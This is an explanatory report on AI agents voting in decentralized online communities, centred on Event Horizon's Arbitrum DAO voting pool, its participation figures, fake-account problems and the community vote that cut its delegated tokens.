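Several online communities now use AI agents in real votes. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that agents on the UOMI Network vote on behalf of token holders under preset rules. In *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, a promoter of the DeGov agent says it is live as an automatic delegate in ENS DAO.

In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO, which governs a blockchain network, delegated 7 million of its ARB tokens for one year to a voting pool run by the company Event Horizon. The tokens were worth roughly $3.5 million at the price Event Horizon later quoted. The pool could vote with them but not spend them. Event Horizon wanted to give small token holders a meaningful say, but only 10 to 15 people voted on a typical proposal in the first six months. A critic in *Event Horizon Updates* pointed out that the company had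 predicted more than 2,600 voters, and that many of the people who voted were already delegates in the DAO.

The company then introduced AI agents. A user answered a few questions in under two minutes, and an agent voted on their behalf from then on. The agent could also read the forum discussion, explain its vote and show the user in advance how it would vote. The number of voters rose from about ten to 150 in two weeks.

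Event Horizon defended the change by asking whether a community would prefer ten people voting by hand or 10,000 agents that match their users' preferences 90% of the time. The 90% figure was hypothetical, and the answer depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. The pool also voted as a block, so a mistake shared by most of its agents would have redirected all 7 million votes.

These agents voted on whether to renew a grant programme, and 79 of the pool's 96 votes were in favour, according to Event Horizon. The published summary gives specific reasons for only a few of the votes in favour, so outsiders could not check how well the votes reflected what users wanted.

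Fake accounts were another problem. After somebody exploited weak identity checks, the company began monitoring internet addresses and blocking services that hide them. Such accounts would be especially profitable in a quadratic funding round. A $20 donation from a single account earns no match, but the same $20 spread over 20 accounts would bring the project $400.

Event Horizon also suggested that its pool abstain whenever it was likely to decide a contentious vote. This would make the experiment safer, but the agents would then vote mainly when their votes made little difference to the outcome.

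In May 2025, L2BEAT, an active delegate in the DAO, objected that the community had never approved the switch to AI agents. It offered members three options: keep the delegation, cut it to 100,000 ARB or end it. The cut won, and *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* records the return of 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. The agents in Event Horizon's own pool had also favored reducing its power, with 189 votes for the cut, 25 for keeping the full delegation and three for ending it, according to the same forum thread.

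Shreves argues in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that a community that pays for higher participation should say whether it means human participation, because otherwise adding agents is the easiest way to raise the number. The pool kept operating after the cut, and in a later vote on moving 8,500 units of the cryptocurrency ether out of the Arbitrum treasury for investment, it recorded 317 votes for and 64 against, according to Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 8,500 ETH from the Treasury to ATMC’s ETH Treasury*. Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) shows 385 votes in a council election that ended on 3 December 2025. Neither record shows how many votes came from agents.
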